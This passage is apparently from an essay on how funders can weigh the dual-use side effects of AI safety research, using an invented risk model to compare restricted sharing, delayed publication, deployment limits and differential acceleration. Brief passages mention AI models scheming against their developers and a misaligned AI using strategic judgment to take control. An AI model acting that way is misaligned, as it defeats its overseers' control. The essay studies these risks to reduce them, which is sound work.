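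They also concede that restricted sharing will often be the wrong choice. It goes against scientific norms of openness, and outsiders can't check a result or build on it if they can't see it. Errors could go unnoticed for longer, which is especially dangerous when a technique only seems to work. Secrets also leak, and a skilled team may be able to reproduce a method from even a vague description.

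Restriction helps only if it reduces the harm by more than it reduces the benefit. If fewer developers get the technique, all four of A's effects could halve, but total risk would still be 3 per cent above the baseline. If keeping the technique from rivals also prevents any rise in race pressure, total risk would be 4 per cent below the baseline, but B would still be better. The developers who miss out may include the careless ones who need the technique most.

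#### Publishing later

A delay gives other safeguards time to catch up, and how much time depends on the kind of research. Soares thinks unusual research is less likely to speed up AI, but could speed it up a lot if it does. He thinks mainstream research is more likely to speed it up, but someone else would probably have had the same idea within months or a few years. He advises both kinds of researcher to be careful about what they publish.

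Suppose an unusual theoretical result has a 2 per cent chance of bringing powerful AI forward by 100 weeks, and an ordinary engineering result has a 50 per cent chance of bringing it forward by four weeks. In expectation, each brings it forward by two weeks. But delaying the engineering result may achieve little if another team is about to publish it.

Waiting also delays the safety benefit, perhaps past the point where developers can use it. Hendrycks and Mazeika cite an estimate, made for the US Department of Defense, that about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions come early in a system's development. A developer that learns of a technique late may find it expensive or impossible to add. They also argue that methods prepared in advance can be very influential in a crisis, when people suddenly become willing to act. A researcher who withholds a method should therefore keep it tested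 and ready to release.

#### Pairing the technique with a limit on deployment

The limit on A could take several forms. Guest and colleagues suggest that governments could require a licence for risky systems and refuse one when the danger is greater than society would accept. Developers could also keep a model on their own servers and offer customers access over the internet. They could then restrict or withdraw the model if outside auditors found a serious fault, which they could not do if they had published its weights.

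If the limit either holds d at 0.6 or fails completely, A is better than B as long as the limit has at least a 70 per cent chance of holding. If the limit holds only partly, d has to stay below about 0.65 for A to be better.

An estimate of d has to cover the whole industry, because d is the chance that dangerous systems from any company come into wide use. Before ChatGPT appeared, Anthropic had built a similar assistant and used it for research without releasing it to the public. Holding it back avoided adding to the excitement about AI, but it couldn't stop OpenAI from launching ChatGPT.

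Limits also have drawbacks. People who would have benefited from the system have to wait for it, and the developer earns less, which may make it less interested in adopting the technique. If only some companies accept the limit, race pressure could rise further. Guest and colleagues warn that enforcing limits by restricting access to large computing clusters could concentrate power in a few hands.

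#### Speeding up the skills that help safety most

Another proposal, differential acceleration, is to deliberately improve the AI abilities that help safety more than they help anything else. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* explains why someone might want this. As AI improves, people may have to hand it nearly all the work of aligning its successors, managing outside threats and making strategic decisions. The AI would then need good judgment on questions whose answers are hard to check, such as whether a new safety argument is sound.

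Companies tend to train abilities that are easy to score, such as programming, so judgment may lag behind. If researchers improved judgment sooner, a company could hand over the work to a less powerful model. Redwood Research prefers to hand over to AI that is only slightly more capable than the work requires, because less capable models are probably less likely to be scheming, meaning secretly working against their developers.

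*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* describes another possible benefit. AI with good strategic judgment might recognise that building still more powerful AI is too dangerous, and help people arrange a pause. But if that AI were misaligned, better strategic judgment could help it take control.

The proposal's main drawback is that a lack of the same skills may also be holding back capability research, where people have to choose promising experiments from unclear evidence. An ability that looks narrow can lead to broader gains. Chain-of-thought prompting looked like a simple trick but helped inspire the training of much more capable reasoning models. A company might also use the improved judgment to move faster instead of stopping at a smaller model.

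Suppose that in the invented model the improved AI helps with oversight and lowers o from 0.3 to 0.2. This would offset a rise in c from 0.5 to about 0.67, but the project would beat B only if c stayed below about 0.59. Redwood Research mostly assumes that developers have dealt with scheming separately. Without that assumption, o might not fall at all, and more direct work on alignment could be a safer use of the money.

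### What other people will build on it

Whether a result makes the world safer depends partly on what others will do with it. Each finding makes some later findings easier to reach, and these can lead either to superintelligent AI that people know how to align or to superintelligent AI that they don't. A finding is good if having it today makes it more likely that people reach the first kind before the second, given what other researchers are already doing. The same finding could be harmful at one time and helpful five years later.

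Research on robustness, which aims to keep a model reliable on unusual inputs, can also advance capabilities. An alignment researcher might want a model's good behaviour to hold in new situations, but a capability team could use the same method to make an agent succeed at tasks it had never seen. Before publishing, the researcher should ask who else would want the result and what they could use it for besides alignment. A method that makes existing products slightly better is less worrying than one that makes a new kind of system possible.

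In the invented model, Project A raises total risk by 3 per cent if nobody has limited deployment, and lowers it by 17.5 per cent if somebody has. The limit alone does not reduce risk, because d is already 0.6 without A. A funder who scored each proposal separately would therefore reject both A and the limit, although together they are her best option.

Her choice also changes if another funder has decided to pay for A. Adding B would lower total risk by about 7 per cent, while adding the limit would lower it by 20 per cent. Before A is finished, she should pay for the limit or for the policy work that makes one possible.

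### How judgment goes wrong

Researchers often judge the side effects of their own projects, and they want to keep working. *Dual-Useness is a Ratio* says that people who join an AI company to work on alignment usually look for a project with a good ratio, don't find one, and settle for one just good enough that they can tell their acquaintances a positive story about it. The author expects people who have many ideas and drop them easily to choose better projects than people attached to one big idea. The post bases this on people the author knows of and offers no data.

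A commenter on *a note about differential technological development* points out that a motivated person can reach whatever conclusion they like about a project, because most of the ways it could help alignment haven't happened yet.

Small biases in the estimates add up. Suppose the researcher behind A estimates each of the four effects 20 per cent more favourably, so that m falls a little further and c, d and r rise a little less. Each new figure looks as reasonable as the old one, but A now appears to lower total risk by 16 per cent and to beat B. If a critic estimates each effect 20 per cent less favourably, A appears to raise total risk by 24 per cent.

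A funder can look for signs of bias by checking whether the uncertain estimates all favour the project. If five such estimates were independent and equally likely to err in either direction, all five would favour the project about once in 32 times. Real estimates are rarely independent, so this pattern doesn't prove bias, but it is a good reason to ask for a second opinion.

A researcher may claim that a safety-relevant skill is easy to improve because companies have neglected it. When asked about side effects, they may also claim that outsiders can't speed up capabilities because companies have already tried everything easy. If the skill is also useful for capability research, these claims are unlikely to both be true.

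Guest and colleagues recommend that applicants explain in detail why a project reduces risk, and that outside experts then look for faults in the explanation. The funder could also ask a critic to estimate the same parameters without seeing the applicant's numbers. Applicants could write down in advance which test results would make them stop or withhold a method. Expert review won't settle everything, since some of Guest and colleagues' own reviewers disagreed with their examples of research with an especially good ratio.

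Bias can also come from having many funders. Suppose a project is slightly harmful and ten funders judge it independently, each with a 30 per cent chance of mistakenly approving it. The chance that at least one will fund it is 97 per cent. This problem is called the unilateralist's curse. A funder who likes a proposal with doubtful side effects should therefore find out whether others have turned it down, and why.

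### When to report "sign unknown"

Sometimes the funder can't tell whether a project would raise or lower total risk. She should report "sign unknown" when a plausible change to one number would reverse the result and she has no good evidence about which side of the break-even point that number is on. Project A without the limit is one such case, because the break-even value of d is about 0.73 and the evidence on deployment is consistent with anything from 0.6 to 0.96.

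Project A's central estimate of +3 per cent is close to zero, but the true effect could be large in either direction, so the report should not say that the project has little effect. It should give the range, the number that reverses the result and the evidence that would settle the question.

The case for the other two options is stronger. B lowers total risk unless it has side effects she has missed, and she can look for some of those with before-and-after tests. A with the limit lowers total risk if the limit holds and the technique brings m below about 0.14. Experiments can give some evidence about m, while a forecast of d without a limit depends on decisions companies haven't made yet.

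She also doesn't have to refuse a project because the sign of its net effect is unknown. If she refused every such project, she would exclude most work that improves real products, and researchers would lose the practice Christiano values. She could pay for a small trial of A on a model the developer doesn't plan to release, and make the rest of the grant depend on the results and on a signed agreement to limit deployment. If she can't get that agreement, she should fund B.
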